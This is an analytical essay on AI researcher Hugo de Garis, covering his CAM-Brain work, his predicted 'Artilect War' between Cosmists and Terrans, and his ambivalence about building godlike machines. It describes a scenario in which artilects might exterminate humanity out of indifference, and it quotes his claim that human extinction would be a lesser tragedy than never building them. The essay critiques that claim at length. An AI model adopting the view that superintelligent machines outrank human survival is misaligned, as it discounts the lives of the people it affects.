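# Hugo de Garis's divided position on building superintelligent machines

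## Who is Hugo de Garis, and what war does he predict?

Hugo de Garis is a retired artificial intelligence researcher, born in Sydney in 1947. He called his work brain building. He evolved small neural networks and hoped to join tens of thousands of them into an artificial brain. Since 1989 he has predicted that work of this kind will lead to machines of godlike intelligence, and that humanity will split over whether to build them. He expects the dispute to end in a war that kills billions of people in the second half of the 21st century. He has mostly counted himself among those who want the machines built, though part of him objects.

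### The brain builder

De Garis recounts his life in *The Artilect War* (2001), a manuscript that circulated online before the book of the same name came out in 2005. He studied applied mathematics and theoretical physics in Australia, tutored Cambridge undergraduates in mathematics, and then worked with computers in Brussels. He grew bored and, at 40, went back to university for a doctorate in AI. In 1992 he moved to Japan, where he worked from 1993 to the end of 1999 at ATR, a telecommunications research laboratory near Kyoto. He then worked at Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels that went bankrupt in 2001, at Utah State University until 2006, and at the Chinese universities of Wuhan and Xiamen until he retired in 2010. Since then, according to the interviewer Nikola Danaylov in *Hugo de Garis on AI* (2012), he has studied graduate-level mathematics and physics and put his lectures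 on YouTube.

De Garis began this research in his doctorate, by evolving networks of artificial neurons to make a pair of stick legs walk. Each network had 16 neurons, each connected to itself and to all the others, which makes 256 connections. He wrote the strength of each connection as eight binary digits, so a string of 2,048 digits described a whole network. A genetic algorithm (a program that imitates natural selection) started with about a hundred random strings, built the network that each one described, and measured how far it made the legs walk. It copied the best strings with small random changes, discarded the worst, and repeated the process hundreds of times until the legs walked well. De Garis then evolved other networks to turn, to detect a signal or to choose between actions. He thought a big enough collection of these modules would deserve to be called a brain.

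Ordinary computers were too slow for that. In 1992 de Garis heard about chips that rewire themselves according to a string of digits, and he realised that the string could serve as the chromosome, so evolution could run in the circuits themselves. This idea became the CAM-Brain project at ATR, named after the cellular automata machine. Its networks grew as trails through a grid of cells, each of which changed state according to the states of its neighbours. In 1993, when most people in the field worked with tens or hundreds of neurons, he announced that he would build a brain of a billion neurons by 2001.

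In the abstract of a talk at George Mason University, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, de Garis still expected to reach his target of a billion neurons on time. In a later talk there, *ATR's Artificial Brain Project*, he called this the "original aim". The engineer Michael Korkin did build the machine, and it could evolve a module of about 1,000 neurons in seconds. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, by de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, put its capacity at up to 40 million neurons; by 2001 the figure was 75 million. De Garis called this "only one order of magnitude off", but that was generous, because the figure was the machine's capacity and nobody had yet designed a brain to put in it. His team was evolving modules one at a time, for tasks such as detecting whether a line moved up or down, and some modules would not evolve.

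The project ended there. In August 2002 the writer Damien Broderick reposted de Garis's account of how it ended, under the title *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*. According to that account, Starlab had not paid its hardware supplier in full, so the supplier switched the machine off over the internet, and then Starlab collapsed. De Garis had seen the machine running for about a month. Four machines existed, and he supposed that most of them were gathering dust. He started again in China with a four-year grant of 3 million yuan to build a brain of 15,000 modules, but retired before the four years were up.

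Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and a friendly critic and colleague of de Garis, had already seen a deeper problem than money. In his profile *Hugo de Garis*, he pointed out that someone had to specify exactly which outputs a module should give for which inputs before the machine could evolve it. Much of what a mind learns, such as how to deal with other minds, does not come in that form. These problems don't refute the prediction of war, and de Garis himself says that others will succeed if he fails. But he did not build the billion-neuron brain by the date he had forecast.

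### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

De Garis uses the word "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", for a machine of godlike intelligence, trillions of trillions of times above the human level. He derives that figure from numbers of atoms and switching speeds. He calls the question of whether humans or artilects should be the dominant species "species dominance", and he expects it to dominate politics in this century as the ownership of capital did in the last.

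De Garis calls someone who favours building artilects a Cosmist. He insists that a Cosmist therefore accepts the risk of human extinction, because artilects might one day find humans a nuisance and remove them. A Terran opposes building artilects because of that risk, and holds that the only way to reduce it to zero is never to build one. Both camps already appear in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), an essay he wrote in May 1989, though he calls the second "Terras" there.

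De Garis added Cyborgs later, partly because readers kept asking about them. A Cyborg wants to become an artilect by adding components to their own brain. De Garis calls it naive to hope, as some people do, that everyone could become artilects together and so avoid the dispute. That would work only if all of humanity converted at the same rate. He also estimates that a grain of matter the size of a sugar crystal, used to its physical limits, could out-compute the brain it sat in by a factor of trillions. Terrans would see the person carrying it as an artilect with a human face, which would be more alarming because it would be hard to spot. So the Cyborgs end up on the Cosmist side, and their presence brings the war closer.

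Others besides de Garis have used the word "Cosmist." The Russian Cosmists of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, among them the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, hoped that settling space would perfect the human race and make it immortal. Goertzel (2010), in *What Is Cosmism?*, uses the name for a practical philosophy of exploring and enjoying the cosmos and seeking joy, growth and freedom for all beings. He finds all three uses broadly harmonious, but they differ on what happens to people. Goertzel expects some people to stay human with more options and others to merge with their technology, which is closer to de Garis's Cyborg position than to his Cosmist one. Only de Garis defines Cosmists by their answer to one question, whether to build superintelligent machines, and his Cosmists accept human extinction as one of the risks.

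### How the war comes about

De Garis sets out the forecast most neatly in a paper he gave at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, also called *The Artilect War*. He predicts that researchers will use molecule-sized robots to learn how the brain works, engineers will copy what they find, and machines with artificial brains will become the world's largest industry. Household robots will get cleverer every year, and owners will trade in old ones for better talkers, much as they did with personal computers, until they notice that the gap between the robots' intelligence and their own is closing. They will then start to ask how clever the robots will get and whether anyone should set a limit.

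Political parties form around the answers. The debate becomes more hostile, and then people begin to assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and set fire to robot factories.

In the 2001 manuscript, de Garis gives the Terrans at least an even chance of winning while their enemies are still human, but no chance against advanced artilects. They therefore have to strike before such machines exist. They seize the world government that he expects to exist by mid-century and begin a purge meant to kill millions of Cosmists and Cyborgs. The Cosmists have followed the same reasoning and prepared their own weapons and plans, so they hit back at once, and the Artilect War begins. This is the ordinary logic of preventive war, and it is the most persuasive part of the forecast because war can start without anyone being stupid, as long as the Terrans believe time is against them and the Cosmists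 know this.

De Garis's scenario has changed considerably between tellings. In 1989 he foresaw a bitter conflict on a "planetary and military scale", gave no death toll, and wondered whether the Cosmists could be sent to a distant planet. In the 2001 manuscript, the trouble starts with an incident, such as a household machine poisoning its owners or soldier robots running out of control. The United Nations tries to ban further progress, countries that depend on robots for income resist for a while, and eventually every government turns Terran. A few hundred Cosmists then found a secret colony on an asteroid, disguised as a mining business, where they develop both artilects and weapons. The Terrans find out, each side threatens to annihilate the other, and the standoff breaks down. If the Terrans win, a new generation of Cosmists tries again, until one generation succeeds.

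De Garis offers that story as an example and says the details hardly matter. His 2001 and 2008 versions differ on who governs the earth and who attacks first, but both lead to war. The forecast rests mainly on what he calls a gut feeling that two groups who hate each other enough and are equally well armed will fight a major war.

De Garis's forecast also depends on "climbing time", his term for the years between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and the moment when that intelligence rises sharply. He concedes that if this period is shorter than about five years, nobody will have time to form camps and there will be no Artilect War. He expected it to last at least ten years and to start no earlier than 2030.

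De Garis's evidence that people would divide comes from his lectures, where he asks audiences to vote on whether to build artilects despite the risk. He had expected one in ten to side with the Cosmists, but something close to half did. Raising a hand at a lecture commits no one to anything, however, and he himself thinks that most people will turn Terran once the matter is serious. Such a lopsided split might lead to a short purge instead of a world war. De Garis considers this possibility and rejects it because he expects the Cosmists to see the trouble coming and prepare for it.

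Goertzel doubts the war for another reason. He suspects that religion, money and national pride would cause any future world war, with the argument over artilects mixed in. De Garis's own account of the arms race somewhat supports this view, since the American and Chinese militaries both build intelligent soldier robots because neither dares fall behind. The two countries could fight a terrible war without Terrans in command on either side.

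### Where the billions come from

"Gigadeath" is de Garis's word for deaths in the billions. He gets that number by extending a graph of war deaths to the end of the 21st century. In the 2008 paper, the curve has three historical points: 1 million dead in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War, and 50 to 100 million in the Second.

The projected death toll depends heavily on the type of curve drawn. If the Napoleonic Wars are plotted at 1815, the Second World War at 1945 and the Artilect War at 2090, and deaths grow by a constant percentage a year, the last war kills between 4 and 17 billion people. The upper figure is about twice the number now alive. A straight line through the same two earlier points gives between 100 and 210 million. The First World War is nearer to the steep curve than to the line, but one point in the middle is very little support for a projection over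 145 years. The graph also plots only enormous wars, so it doesn't reflect the decades after 1945 without one. At best, it could show how many people a major war would kill if one broke out, but it gives no reason to think such a war is more likely.

His other starting figure is no better supported. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), de Garis extrapolates from 200 million political deaths in the 20th century. That total covers the whole century and includes purges and genocides, so it is not comparable to the toll of a single war. By 2008 he had changed the figure to 300 million. He cites no source for either number.

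He didn't need the graph to make it believable that a war late in this century could kill billions. His 1989 essay had already mentioned the danger of a nuclear war that would kill that many people with weapons that existed then. He does need an argument that the war he predicts will happen.

### Two kinds of catastrophe

De Garis describes two wars that could kill billions of people. In the Artilect War, humans kill each other over machines that nobody has yet built in their advanced form. In a species dominance war, a term from the glossary of the 2001 manuscript, the artilects already exist and defeat their makers. This might hardly be a war, since de Garis compares it to a person swatting a mosquito and thinks the artilects might get rid of humanity out of indifference.

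De Garis calls a war between humans almost certain. Extermination by artilects "may be remote", he writes, but nobody can exclude it, and the Terrans will not live with even a small chance of it. He predicts that, to escape a possible extermination, people will start a war that kills most of them. Even so, he thinks humanity is more likely to survive this war than a decision by artilects to exterminate it.

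"Gigadeath" strictly refers to the war, since de Garis derived the number from a graph of wars, but he doesn't always keep to that meaning. When he asks himself whether he would go on if his research led to billions of deaths, the killers could be Terrans, Cosmists or artilects. He feels guilty about all three possibilities because he evolves circuits without understanding how they work, and he believes that artilects will have to come about in the same way. Nobody could then predict how they would treat people, which is also one of the best arguments the Terrans have for striking first.

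## Which side has he said he is on?

De Garis joined neither camp when he first described them. In his May 1989 essay, he compared AI researchers to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about what splitting the atom might lead to. He expected artilects to make random changes to themselves and keep the ones that worked, and he was plainly worried that any sympathy for humans their makers had put in might not last. But he also imagined a worldwide ban on artilects and asked whether it should last forever. He asked, without giving an answer, whether one could argue that humanity had a "moral duty" to start the next major phase of evolution, and that failing to do so would be a crime on a cosmic scale.

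### A Cosmist in the newspapers

By August 1997, de Garis had told Wired News that "ultimately I'm a Cosmist". The cryptographer Hal Finney (1997) summarised the interview in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a mailing list post of 28 August. In his summary, the Cosmists escape into space and leave the Earth to the Terrans. If that was the plan, Cosmism was perhaps an easier position to hold in 1997 than in 2001, when de Garis insisted that every Cosmist accepts the risk of human extinction.

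His next statements were blunter. An archived Wikipedia article, *Hugo de Garis*, quotes him in the New York Times Magazine of 1 August 1999: "Humans should not stand in the way of a higher form of evolution." He added that it was human destiny to create these machines. In March 2000 he debated in Zurich with Kevin Warwick, a cybernetics professor known for experiments connecting his own body to machines. A headline about the debate labelled de Garis "Cosmist" and Warwick "Terran", and credited de Garis with the first shot in the Artilect War.

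De Garis asked Warwick which side he was on, and Warwick said he was against building artilects. De Garis felt a shiver and thought of the Bolsheviks and Mensheviks, whose intellectual quarrel came before a civil war. That side was a poor fit for Warwick, however. As the Wikipedia article points out, his research is about merging people with machines, which makes him more of a Cyborg.

De Garis was also warning about the danger during the same months. In January 2000 the Australian newspaper The Age reported his fear that his experiments might lead to the extermination of the human race. Terry Colvin (2000) forwarded the article to a mailing list in the post *AI*. In April, according to another mailing-list post, *Hugo de Garis*, he announced on his website that he had finished three weeks of filming for a Discovery Channel film about the likelihood of a war over species dominance and about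 "people like me" who build the brains. Depending on the newspaper, a reader at the turn of the century could have seen him described as a prophet of godlike machines or as a man frightened of them.

### "I'm both"

In his February 2001 essay, de Garis asks, "So which am I, a Cosmist or a Terran?" and answers, "I'm both." He calls himself "quite schizophrenic," using the word loosely to mean that his mind is divided. He says a true Cosmist would keep quiet and get on with the work, whereas he wants humanity to have the chance to stop artilects before they exist.

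De Garis gives a longer answer in the 2001 manuscript of *The Artilect War*. "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist," he writes, but he soon adds that he is "not 100% Cosmist" and that part of him is Terran. He would be proud on his deathbed to be known as the father of the artificial brain. But he is horrified that history might condemn him as the "father of gigadeath", and he gives a personal reason: the Nazis gassed his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he had lived for years with what that did to her family. A page or so later he sums up his position by saying that he is Terran publicly, because he is trying to raise the alarm, and Cosmist privately.

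The dates don't support reading these two texts as a change of mind, from "both" in February to "deep down, a Cosmist" later in the year. The manuscript's title page lists him at Utah State University, where he went after Starlab failed in June 2001, but the second chapter describes the job in Brussels as new. He probably wrote much of the manuscript before the February essay and updated the title page afterwards. The two answers may well be from the same few months, and they differ mainly in how much weight he gives to the Cosmist side.

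### Ten years on the fence

In the manuscript, de Garis says that for about ten years he presented the Terran and Cosmist cases in an "on the one hand, on the other hand" way. Then his friends began to call him a hypocrite, because he expected humanity to pick a side but would not pick one himself. He thought this was fair and chose a side, saying that he was a Cosmist in his heart.

The 1989 essay matches the start of his story, since it puts the Cosmist case as a question and sets out the Terran fears beside it. The end matches less closely, because he had told Wired News he was a Cosmist by August 1997, a little over eight years after he wrote the essay. The gap matters little, since "about ten years" could be a loose way of saying eight, or he may have been giving talks on the subject before 1989.

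Choosing the Cosmist side didn't settle the question for de Garis. In February 2001, more than three years after the Wired News interview, he still answered "I'm both". His friends had accused him of refusing to answer, and he could answer that complaint by picking a side without becoming any surer of it. His scheme also left him little room for a middle position, since he says in the manuscript that the decision whether to build artilects has a "binary answer". The word "Cosmist" may therefore show which way he would vote if he had to, but little about how firmly he holds that view.

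### From the 2005 book to 2026

According to *Why “The Artilect War” by Hugo de Garis is a Must Read*, a review on Valerie Cullers's website, de Garis's 2005 book gives the arguments for and against building artilects in separate chapters, as the manuscript did. The reviewer doesn't assign him to a camp, but she read the book more as a warning than as a case for Cosmism. She found his words "eerily similar" to those of Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk about the dangers of AI.

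In the paper he gave in Memphis in 2008, de Garis wrote that "most people, like myself, are highly ambivalent about artilect building". He didn't call himself a Cosmist or a Terran, and he no longer ranked the two sides or used the phrase "deep down". The paper was short and written for a conference of AI researchers, with separate sections for the Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg arguments, so he may simply have left out the personal part. Still, "highly ambivalent" is a weaker commitment than anything he had said about himself since 1997.

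The Lifeboat Foundation, an organisation concerned with threats to human survival, posted a summary of an undated interview under the title *Hugo de Garis*. In it, he advises people who want to stay relevant as AI takes over more work to merge with the machines. This is the Cyborg option, which he called naive in 2001. He could consistently hold both views, because in 2001 he objected that merging would not prevent the war, while in the interview he recommends it as a way for people to avoid becoming useless.

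De Garis has recently returned to the subject in public, discussing the future of AI with Ben Goertzel in 2025 and meeting him again for a debate at Future Day 2026, an event about the long-term future. Lifeboat Foundation's listing, *Ben Goertzel responds*, shows that de Garis opened the debate with a statement of more than 20 minutes. The advertised question was whether the Artilect War is inevitable and whether humanity should accept becoming the "number two" species. The listing doesn't place him on either side.

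The latest evidence is a 90-minute video interview. According to the summary in Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (2026), posted on 10 June, he "personally remains torn", admiring the grandeur of superhuman intelligence while recognising the danger. The word "torn" is the summariser's and may not be his own. The credits link to the books and social media accounts of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody can control superintelligence, so he is probably the interviewer, though the credits don't identify him as such.

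By this account, de Garis is so impressed by current AI systems that he treats them almost as intellectual companions. He also doubts that humanity can guarantee lasting control over machines that keep improving themselves. That doubt could lead someone to support a ban, but nothing in the summary shows that he does. If the summary is accurate, his position has changed very little since 2001, despite great changes in the machines.

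### What "torn" could mean

De Garis's statements don't all describe the same kind of conflict. He might believe both that artilects ought to exist and that humanity ought to survive, and be unable to rank the two. He comes closest to this in the February 2001 essay, where he feels a "terrible burden of responsibility" for both. But just before that, he ranks them. He says that the extinction of humanity would be a lesser tragedy than never seeing artilects born, and admits that this is monstrous "in human terms". His conflict in 2001 therefore looks more like grief over the possible loss of humanity than indecision about which matters more.

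Another possibility is that he has made his judgment and his feelings pull against it. The passage about his mother-in-law supports this reading, since he says her murder taught him what genocide means "at an emotional level" and doesn't offer it as an argument against artilects. But his feelings are at least as divided as his opinions, and not all of them are on the Terran side. He says he is a Cosmist in his heart, and he describes the prospect of building godlike creatures with religious awe.

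In the 2008 paper, de Garis describes people who are awed by what artilects could become and horrified by the prospect of a war that kills billions. These feelings don't directly conflict, since a wholehearted Cosmist could also dread the war and might simply wish that the Terrans would give way. Terrans object to the risk of extermination, so horror at the war alone doesn't make anyone part Terran. Fear of extermination would, and de Garis has expressed that fear too, in The Age in 2000 and apparently again in 2026. When he says that part of him is Terran, he seems to conflate the two fears.

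The formula "publicly Terran, privately Cosmist" suggests instead that he holds a personal preference alongside a public duty. He would like to see artilects built, but he thinks humanity should be able to stop the Cosmists "if that is what most human beings choose". This is probably the most coherent way to understand him, because someone can want a thing and also believe that others are entitled to refuse it.

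The formula is wrong on both counts, though. His Cosmism was hardly private after he told Wired News and the New York Times Magazine about it, and he repeated it in the opening chapter of a book for the general public. His public position isn't Terran either. Terrans want nobody to build artilects, whereas de Garis wants people to debate the matter in good time, and he says in the same chapter that it would be premature to stop research on artificial brains. A convinced Cosmist who believed in majority rule could say all of that. De Garis thinks a true Cosmist would keep quiet, but his definition of a Cosmist doesn't require it. His warnings are good evidence that he cares about consent, but much weaker evidence that part of him opposes the machines.

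### Are most people torn?

In the 2001 manuscript, de Garis predicts that billions of people will come to feel divided, as he does, and in the 2008 paper he says he has noticed that most people already do. He makes the later remark while reporting his yes-or-no audience votes, which usually fall between 60/40 in favour of building artilects and 60/40 against.

These votes can't show that anyone is ambivalent. If half of an audience of 100 is certain that humanity should build artilects and the other half is certain that it should not, the vote is 50/50 even though nobody is torn. If all 100 are so torn that they vote as if by tossing a coin, the result is again about 50/50. A deeply ambivalent audience could also vote 90/10, if nearly everyone leaned slightly the same way. De Garis himself would presumably have counted as a "yes" in 2001, and the vote would not have recorded his dread.

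To find out whether people are torn, he would have to ask something different. He could let them answer "I don't know", ask how sure they are, or ask the same people again a month later and see how many switch. He could also ask separately how much the prospect attracts them and how much it frightens them, since an ambivalent person should score high on both. In his question he mentions only the risk that artilects will exterminate humanity and leaves out the war, although horror at the war is half of the ambivalence he describes. He may have had good reason to think people are torn, from conversations after the talks for instance, but this is only his impression.

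His two uses of the votes also conflict. He argues that such an even split will make the war more bitter, which is plausible if each half of the audience means what it says. But if most people are as ambivalent as he is, they seem more likely to put off a decision or accept a compromise than to kill for either side. De Garis could reply that their views will harden as the machines improve.

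## Why does he want godlike machines built, and in what sense is this religious?

In the 2001 manuscript, de Garis gives six arguments for building artilects, and the 2008 paper repeats all of them in brief. Two of them, which he calls "passive", are about why artilects will be hard to stop. He argues that once the world economy runs on artificial brains, the people who own the companies will defend them, and that the American and Chinese militaries will continue in secret if the public turns hostile. These arguments support his forecast that someone will build artilects, but they don't show that building them is a good idea. He recognizes this, and ends his chapter on the technology by remarking that "can" does not imply "ought".

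He also argues that evolution made people curious, and that they will build artilects for the same reason Hillary climbed Everest. He adds that people in a rich, peaceful world under one government will get bored and need a great project. This too is mostly a prediction, and bored people could find projects that carry no risk of extinction. His real reasons for wanting artilects are his beliefs about the universe and evolution, and a feeling he calls religious.

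### The big picture

De Garis considers the "big picture" argument his strongest. People live for about 80 years in a universe that is billions of years old and contains a trillion trillion stars. "As humans, we are nothing," he writes in the manuscript, and he thinks the extinction of the species would not matter to the universe. An artilect could live forever, leave the earth easily and discover things that people could not understand even if it explained them. Cosmists would take part in something larger than human life by building one.

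The comparison with the stars counts against artilects too, since even one the size of an asteroid is tiny and insignificant beside a galaxy. If size decides what matters, the artilect hardly matters either, and if it can matter because of what it thinks and feels, so can a person. The argument is stronger when it concerns what artilects could do. Someone who thinks that understanding the universe is one of the best things anyone can do has a reason to want a mind that is much better at it, however big the universe is.

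De Garis says that never building artilects would be a "cosmic tragedy", but he also thinks it "almost certain" that a vast number of civilisations elsewhere have already built them, and that these artilects ignore us as we ignore moss. This is his answer to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked where all the aliens were. If he is right, the cosmos already has many artilects and would lose very little if humanity decided not to add one. He could reply that every artilect is precious, however many others exist. But by the same reasoning, the human species is no less worth saving because others like it may exist.

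### The next step in evolution

De Garis sees artilects as the next step up in evolution. In his February 2001 essay, he says it would be a tragedy to "freeze evolution at the puny human level", and in the 2008 paper he has the Cosmists say that humanity's destiny is to be the "stepping stone" to a higher form of being.

The idea is most attractive when applied to the past. If evolution had stopped when fish were the cleverest animals, there would have been no music or mathematics. Most people would call that a great loss, although no fish could have understood what was missing. Perhaps humans are now in the position of the fish. If so, our inability to imagine what artilects would care about isn't evidence that it would be worthless.

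But the fish did not have to decide anything, and they still exist. The people whom artilects might exterminate have plans and children, and can object. If humanity never built an artilect, there would be no artilect to miss out on its life. Philosophers disagree about whether failing to create a good life is a loss at all, let alone one to weigh against a death. De Garis assumes that it is when he calls never building artilects a greater tragedy than human extinction, but he doesn't argue for this. Picturing evolution as a ladder doesn't support his case either, because natural selection has no goal and favours whatever leaves descendants, intelligent or not.

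### A religion for people who reject religion

De Garis rejects traditional faiths, and in the manuscript he dismisses souls, miracles and life after death as "prescientific superstitions". But in his fifties he became more interested in the religious impulse, which he noticed in nearly every culture and in himself. Friends of his were dying, and his second wife had died of lung cancer at 62. He had always looked for awe in science, in books of galaxy photographs and in films with stars in the background. He was deeply moved the day he thought of Cosmism as a "scientist's religion".

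To explain why he doesn't stop his work, he describes "religious awe that goes to the very depth of my soul" in the manuscript's opening chapter. This accounts for his motive well, but feeling awe at something doesn't by itself mean one should build it. A Terran could agree that an artilect would be the most awesome thing in the solar system and still want to prevent it.

De Garis even calls the artilect "an object of worship" for someone who builds brains for a living, and a god of a type he can believe in. This worship is odd because the god doesn't exist yet and he hopes to help build it. He never suggests praying to artilects or obeying them. He compares an artilect to a pyramid, which a pharaoh builds to leave a mark after his death, and also thinks of it as a child.

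The comparison with a child comes from the most personal argument in the chapter. De Garis would like to be immortal. He then wonders why he shouldn't also be a little cleverer, so that he could follow string theory more easily, and then trillions of times cleverer. But if he grew into an artilect the size of an asteroid, the new mind would swamp the old one, and in a sense he would have died. So he asks why he shouldn't skip the stages in between, build the artilect from scratch and treat it as his offspring. This is why he is a Cosmist and not a Cyborg. It also means his religion, unlike most, doesn't offer the believer an afterlife.

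The belief that building artilects is humanity's destiny is different again, because it makes a claim on people who don't share the feeling. A person can feel awe or worship alone, but if the whole species has a duty to produce its successor, those who refuse are standing in the way. De Garis compares Cosmism to early Islam, which gave the Arabs a common purpose and the energy for conquest, and he expects fanaticism on its behalf to help cause the Artilect War. In the same chapter that announces this new religion, he predicts that billions will die as a result.

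He says that Cosmism, unlike the older religions, is compatible with science. That is true to the extent that it needs no miracles, only machines that engineers might one day build. But physics and neuroscience can at most show that artilects are possible, not that anyone has a duty to build them, so they don't support the doctrine of destiny.

### From Cosmism to deism

Ten years later, in *From cosmism to deism*, de Garis (2011) argued that the prospect of artilects makes a creator of the universe more plausible. He reasoned that if a human, the physicist Alan Guth, could work out mathematically how one might make a baby universe, an artilect might build one. Many stars are billions of years older than the sun, so other species may have built artilects long ago, and an artilect in some other universe may have made ours. As further support, he pointed out that the constants of physics seem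 finely tuned for life and that the laws of nature are deeply mathematical.

He is open to deism, the belief in a creator, but finds theism "ridiculous" because it holds that the creator also cares about individual people. He argues against this by citing the victims of the 20th century's wars and purges, many of whom presumably expected their god to protect them. The god he is prepared to believe in therefore resembles the godlike machines he wants to build, in being immensely intelligent and quite possibly indifferent to humans.

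His argument shows at most that a universe could have a maker. To show that ours probably has one, he would need evidence about how often artilects arise and whether they can and do make universes, and he has none. He also admits that the origin of the first deity would remain a mystery. Even if he is right, that doesn't establish what humanity should do, since a maker who doesn't care about people has presumably not assigned them a destiny.

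### Apocalyptic AI

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compares popular books on robotics with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In those writings, God will soon overthrow a corrupt world, and the faithful will live forever in a new kingdom, in perfected bodies. Geraci finds the same plot in the books of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They believe the body holds people back, and they expect technological evolution to save everyone by letting people upload their minds into machines and live forever. Geraci calls this "Apocalyptic AI" and counts de Garis's 2005 book among the works that support it.

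De Garis fits part of the pattern very well. He despairs at how short and limited human lives are, thinks artilects are probably inevitable, and expects something like gods to arrive. But he fits the part about salvation badly. He says in the manuscript that many people will want a computer to scan their brains because it would make them immortal in a way, but he thinks the human part would soon shrink to nothing inside an artilect. He doesn't expect to live to see an advanced artilect. His story has a great final battle, but it is a strange apocalypse because the faithful may be wiped out along with everyone else.

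One of Geraci's citations may also make de Garis sound more devout than he is. Geraci cites the 2005 book as suggesting that the laws of physics may make supremely intelligent machines inevitable. In the 2001 manuscript, de Garis presents a similar idea as something that hypothetical super-artilects might believe, in a scenario he calls science fiction "even by my standards". If Geraci has this passage in mind, it is closer to a joke than to a statement of de Garis's beliefs.

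Geraci argues that the predictions influence public debate and research funding whether or not they are plausible, and he doesn't try to settle whether they are true. His comparison can't refute de Garis, because a belief with religious origins can still be correct, and whether anyone can build an artilect depends on facts about brains and computers.

The comparison does give readers a reason to be careful when a conclusion satisfies a wish. De Garis attributes theists' beliefs to "wishful thinking" in an indifferent universe, but he admits that artilects would partly satisfy his own spiritual longing. By his own standard, he should be suspicious of how magnificent he finds them. Wishful thinking explains his other predictions much less well, since he does not wish for a war that kills billions.

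### From atoms to gods

De Garis bases his description of artilects as godlike on a calculation of how fast they could compute. In the 2008 paper, he estimates that the human brain has 10^11 neurons, each with 10^4 connections that signal at up to 10 bits a second, for a total of 10^16 bit operations a second. For the artilect, he assumes that each atom stores one bit and can switch in a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds). A handheld object has about 10^24 atoms, so it could perform 10^39 operations a second, which he rounds up to 10^40. An artilect the size of an asteroid could reach 10^52, which is 10^36 (a trillion trillion trillion) times the figure for the brain.

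The exponents vary from text to text. In the February 2001 essay, de Garis gives the asteroid 10^55 operations a second, which makes the ratio 10^39. He also says that an asteroid hundreds of kilometres across can contain 10^36 atoms, but a rocky one of that size would have more than 10^44. Since asteroids come in all sizes, he could have chosen almost any such number. He expected engineers to store one bit per atom by about 2020. No computer on the market did so by then, but a delay would not change the ratio.

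Heat is a more serious problem. Ordinary computers give off at least a small, fixed amount of heat whenever they erase a bit. If each of the 10^52 operations erased a bit at room temperature, the asteroid would give off tens of thousands of times as much power as the sun. De Garis knows that ordinary circuits would explode, and he relies on reversible computing, which avoids the heat by never destroying information. So his figure is best read as a guess at what matter might do under perfect engineering, rather than a forecast of what anyone will build.

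### What is one artilect worth?

In the same essay, de Garis says that the first true artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings. He doesn't say whether he is counting one person for every brain's worth of computing. That would fit the 2008 paper, where the speed ratio is also 10^36, but the essay's own figures would give a number a thousand times higher. He may have meant only "unimaginably many". But he uses the claim to argue that human extinction would be the lesser tragedy, so it is worth testing.

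De Garis himself raises the first objection when he says in the essay that speed and size "do not automatically equate to massive intelligence", though he considers them prerequisites. In 2008 he wrote that the best supercomputers were close to the brain's 10^16 operations a second but still far from intelligent by human standards. If 10^16 operations a second counted as one person, each of those machines would have been worth about one human life, and scrapping one would have been a grave matter.

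Even real intelligence doesn't determine moral worth in this way. Few people believe that someone who thinks twice as fast matters twice as much, or that a hospital should treat its patients in order of IQ.

De Garis would have a stronger argument if he based an artilect's value on its experience. In the manuscript, he calculates that an artilect could process as much in one second as 10^30 human brains do in their lifetimes. If it lived the equivalent of that many good lives, its existence might be worth an enormous amount. But the machine would have to be conscious and its life would have to go well, and neither can be inferred from the number of operations it performs. De Garis is open to the view, which he attributes to the physicist Roger Penrose, that consciousness takes more than computing power. He replies that engineers could copy the way nature builds a brain. This may be so, but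 the artilect's value would then depend on what they copied rather than on its number of atoms.

Suppose that one artilect is worth 10^36 people, and that one should multiply the value of an outcome by its chance of happening. Any chance above about 8 in 10^27 of creating an artilect would then justify killing all eight billion people now alive. That is roughly the chance of tossing 87 heads in a row. The required chance is still tiny if future generations are counted. If ten billion people were born every century for the next billion years, extinction would prevent 10^17 lives, and any chance above one in 10^19 would be enough.

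In the manuscript, de Garis recoils from such trades. He imagines "diehard Cosmists" for whom one artilect is worth "a trillion trillion human beings", which is a trillion times less than the value he gives in his own essay. He also says he is not a fanatic who could calmly sacrifice a billion lives for one advanced artilect, though his essay values an artilect at far more than a billion lives. He doesn't resolve this conflict when he asks himself whether he would continue if billions of deaths were certain. He says that his "cold Cosmist side" would go ahead, but that the idea is "totally repulsive" to him as a human being.

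If he believed the valuation and acted on it, he could still grieve for the dead, but no realistic risk to humanity could make him hesitate. He also could not consistently offer humanity a veto. If his warnings lowered the chance of an artilect by just one in a billion, he would have to count that as a loss equal to 10^27 people.

His Terran side must therefore rest on something he doesn't measure on this scale. It could be a belief that nobody may risk other people's lives without their consent, however large the benefit, which would fit his wish to let humanity decide. It could also be attachment to particular people. De Garis writes that he lies awake thinking about what godlike artilects could do, and that hours later he wakes in a sweat from a recurring nightmare in which they kill his descendants.

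## How does he justify his own part, and do critics accept it?

De Garis's friends called him a hypocrite because he would not pick a side. Strangers usually make the simpler complaint that he builds artificial brains while telling everyone that they may lead to billions of deaths. In the 2001 manuscript, de Garis reprints one such attack from the Crypt Newsletter, whose writer called him a "bona fide technoquack" and joked that he wanted his Hollywood screenplay finished before the robots destroyed humanity. De Garis says that people often ask him about this, that this attack hurt more than other criticism, and that his reply is "rather tortured".

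De Garis admits his part. In the Discovery Channel film of 2000, which Bryan Moss described in the mailing-list post *Hugo de Garis*, he says people often ask him whether he is some sort of Frankenstein, and answers, "Yes, I think I am." In his 2008 paper, he told AI researchers that their own community "is creating the problem" and gave his China-Brain Project as the example. He says he feels like part of the problem, dreads the title "father of gigadeath", and traces some of that horror to his mother-in-law's murder at Auschwitz, but none of this explains why he carried on.

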